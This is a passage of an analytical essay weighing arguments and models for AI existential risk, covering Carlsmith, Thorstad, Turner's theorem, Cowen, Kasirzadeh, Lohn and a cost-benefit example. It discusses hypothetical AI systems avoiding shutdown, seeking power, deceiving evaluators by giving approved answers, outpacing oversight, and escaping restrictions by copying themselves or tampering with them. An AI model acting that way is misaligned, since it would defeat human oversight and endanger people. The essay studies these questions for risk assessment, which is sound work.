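Carlsmith's argument depends on the last claim, while most of the support is for the first. Like Svarc, Thorstad thinks the usefulness of power is weak evidence of how much power an agent will seek. He says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

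Calling a system misaligned doesn't close this gap, because a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity with disempowerment, a system would have to care far too little about avoiding that outcome, or want something else so much that it would accept it. The usual examples of faulty goals come from simple systems, such as an agent that learned to open chests with keys, then kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects systems trained on most of human knowledge to make fewer mistakes of this kind. When he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research.

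That refusal is weak evidence because, although it shows that the model can tell which answer people would approve of, a deceptive system would give the same answer. Thorstad acknowledges that a system planning to disempower humanity would have no reason to announce it. He also argues against a broader claim than Carlsmith's premise, which requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power. Small independent risks from many systems can add up to a large one, as with Lifland's 20 developers.

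Thorstad is more persuasive about the mathematics. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. An agent that shuts down can never leave that state, so it loses all its other options. In a simplified version, an agent that stays on can end up in any of nine other states, and it cares only about where it ends up. If you assign ten different rewards to the ten states in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the arrangements, so in this sense staying on is better for most goals.

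Avoiding shutdown falls well short of taking power from humanity, and Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and the outside world still has nine, the same reasoning implies that 91% of goals favour Dreamland. Either engineers can solve the problem by giving agents a Dreamland, or agents would see that its states are much alike, and counting states is then a poor guide to what they will do. Developers also don't assign rewards at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the street and few ways to help her, but it isn't by luck that most people wouldn't rob her.

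These objections show that the theorem doesn't prove AI systems will seek catastrophic power, but they don't determine how likely it is that some will. Garfinkel also told Open Philanthropy that he found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of Carlsmith's report, yet he put the alignment premise at 15%, compared with Thorstad's 0.1%. With Carlsmith's other values unchanged, Garfinkel's figure gives a total of 1.9% and Thorstad's gives 0.013%. The paper's criticisms are good reasons to go below Carlsmith's 40%, but they aren't reasons to choose 0.1% over 15%. Thorstad has said elsewhere that when he calls arguments inconclusive, he leaves readers to decide what the resulting probabilities should be.

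### Cowen's request for a model

Tyler Cowen complained that AI catastrophe had no mathematical model. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes a podcast on which he said that people worried about Covid or climate change can point to many models, some of them with data. *Where's the foom?* quotes a more specific request, for a refereed paper in a leading science journal with a formal model or calibration showing that the risk is fairly high. People suggested three papers, including Carlsmith's report.

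Carlsmith's report doesn't meet the request. An epidemic model starts from measurable quantities and calculates what happens next. If every new case causes two more within five days, 1,000 new cases become 64,000 after 30 days, and a count of only 8,000 would show that the model was wrong somewhere. Carlsmith's chain starts with credences in large events and produces a credence in an even larger one. It doesn't describe how an AI system gains power from month to month or how people respond.

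Defenders of the MTAIR model reply that political steps call for expert judgment, which leaves room for explicit models elsewhere. In a forecast about an Iranian nuclear weapon, for example, analysts could model the technical questions explicitly but would ask specialists whether Iran's leaders would decide to build one. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also notes that people have to forecast new government programmes and new kinds of business without a precedent, though it describes AI as much harder. The appeal to expert judgment is a good answer for the premises about incentives and recovery. It is less convincing for the claim that trained systems will seek power, which is partly technical and is the one that Thorstad finds unsupported.

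Adding equations doesn't help unless someone can measure their inputs. One person built a simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems' skill at deception exceeds people's capacity for oversight. According to *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, Cowen agreed that this was interesting but not actual evidence. Without measurements of how fast deception and oversight improve, the date of the collapse depends on the modeller's assumptions.

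A useful model may be out of reach whether or not the danger is real. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, studied the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They took no position on whether it is true. Instead they worked out what a model would need in order to test a typical argument for it. To test the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, even a crude model has to let the Moon move. By the same logic, a model for the extinction argument has to meet these conditions:

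- It doesn't treat human concerns such as happiness or harm as basic parts of the world. A model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" is useless.
- The agent can change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The agent has at least one realistic way around its restrictions, such as using other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or exploiting something its designers didn't know about.

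The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality. For a rigorous proof, experts would have to find a strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for toy problems and some variants of poker, but not for the real world, and each of the listed conditions makes it harder.

Kovarik and colleagues accept that a model too complex for proofs could still be useful for experiments. Their conditions apply to an argument about unlimited optimisation, so a simpler model might answer a narrower question, such as whether a certain training method makes agents resist shutdown. But if they are right, the lack of the model Cowen wants is poor evidence of safety. Suppose you put the risk at 10%, and think there was a 90% chance that nobody would have a good model by now if the danger were real and a 95% chance if it weren't. The lack of a model should lower your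 estimate only to 9.5%.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that most of the debate assumes a decisive catastrophe, in which an extremely powerful AI causes a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh cites Carlsmith among those who focus on such AI, and quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is by nature a single decisive moment. Under Kasirzadeh's alternative "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken institutions and markets. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to another, and civilisation never recovers.

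This scenario does not require any AI system to seek power, so Carlsmith's chain does not cover it. Assessing each harm separately would also miss the danger. Suppose society suffers one serious shock per decade, and the first has a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse. If society fully recovers between shocks, the total risk over five decades is about 5%. If unrepaired damage doubles the risk with each shock, the last has a 16% chance of causing collapse and the total risk is 28%.

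This objection limits what Carlsmith's 5% covers, but it doesn't show that probabilities can't describe gradual harm. The calculation still multiplies conditional probabilities, in this case the chances of surviving each shock. Carlsmith's damage premise also allows many smaller incidents to add up, provided they come from power-seeking, and MTAIR's 2021 map included slow catastrophes. Nobody has measured how much one decade's damage raises the next decade's risk. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so the accumulative hypothesis is at least as hard to quantify as the decisive one.

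### Belief and plausibility

If a single probability implies too much knowledge, a forecaster could report how much is unknown. Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a method for this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. Its *Plausibility* is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might also have stars. If asked for a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

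For AI, an expert would divide 100% among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first share by the sum of the first two. An expert who says 25% could therefore mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. A policymaker could reasonably pay for more research in the second case, where the expert thinks there is hardly any evidence, but not in the first, where the expert thinks the evidence is complete.

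The gain in honesty comes with a new problem, which is how to combine experts. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe:

| What the rest of each expert's 100% means | Method of combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either method | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

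Dempster's rule discards the cases in which the experts contradict each other and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts those cases as ignorance. The Belief of 32% in the first row is higher than either expert's certainty because the methods treat the experts as independent sources, neither of whom has any evidence against catastrophe. Lohn admits that no method is always right and that some give paradoxical results. Experts also have less practice at estimating Belief than probability. Lohn's main advice, which requires none of this mathematics, is that policymakers should ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one.

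### Pathways without probabilities

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) avoids estimating a probability. Engineers who analyse failure modes often score each one by how likely it is and how easily people would detect it. The paper borrows the name of this method but assigns no calibrated scores. It separates extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and traces the steps that could lead to each. In one pathway, a hazardous AI process affects the world, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, and attempts to recover fail too. In another, people gradually hand over important decisions until they have no realistic way to take them back.

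Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause a financial collapse, for example, doesn't show that scattered human populations wouldn't survive it. They also describe a "capability–control gap" between what AI systems can do and what people can supervise, but neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap.

An official could use this analysis to check whether a safety plan covers recovery as well as prevention, or whether several safeguards depend on the same institution. It doesn't help the official decide whether a better safeguard is worth its price, or which of two pathways should get more money. Those decisions require at least a rough idea of how likely each pathway is and how much the safeguard would help.

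### One decision with a range

Suppose a government is considering a testing rule that would cost 1% of one year's GDP and reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by a tenth. To compare the cost with the benefit, it needs a price for risk. The economist Charles Jones suggests Covid-19 as a benchmark, while acknowledging its many limitations. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and people cut back economic activity so much that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP. That works out to about 13% of a year's GDP for each percentage point of risk.

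| Risk without the rule | Reduction from the rule | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | 0.13% of GDP |
| 0.75% | 0.075 points | 1% of GDP |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 6.7% of GDP |
| 20% | 2 points | 27% of GDP |

At Carlsmith's 5%, the rule is easily worth its cost. A range of 0.1% to 20% does not settle the question, because the rule is worth its cost only if the risk is above 0.75%. Adopting it when the risk is 0.1% wastes about 0.9% of GDP, while rejecting it when the risk is 20% gives up a net benefit of about 26% of GDP, so a government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret should adopt it. A version with the same effect that cost only 0.05% of GDP would be worth adopting anywhere in the range, which is the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

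A government that uses Belief and Plausibility still has to choose how to convert them into a probability. Suppose an expert assigns 0.1% to evidence for catastrophe, 80% to evidence against it and 19.9% to ignorance, so that Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 20%. Lohn's formula gives a probability of about 0.12%, and the government should reject the rule. With the same evidence, splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives a probability of about 10%, and the government should adopt the rule.

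All of this assumes the rule works. It might instead drive development to less careful companies and raise the risk by a twentieth, which would turn a 20% risk into 21%. Given that possibility, a government that judges each option by its worst possible outcome should reject the rule, while one that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should still adopt it. Learning that the risk was exactly 20% wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the uncertainty is about what the rule would do.
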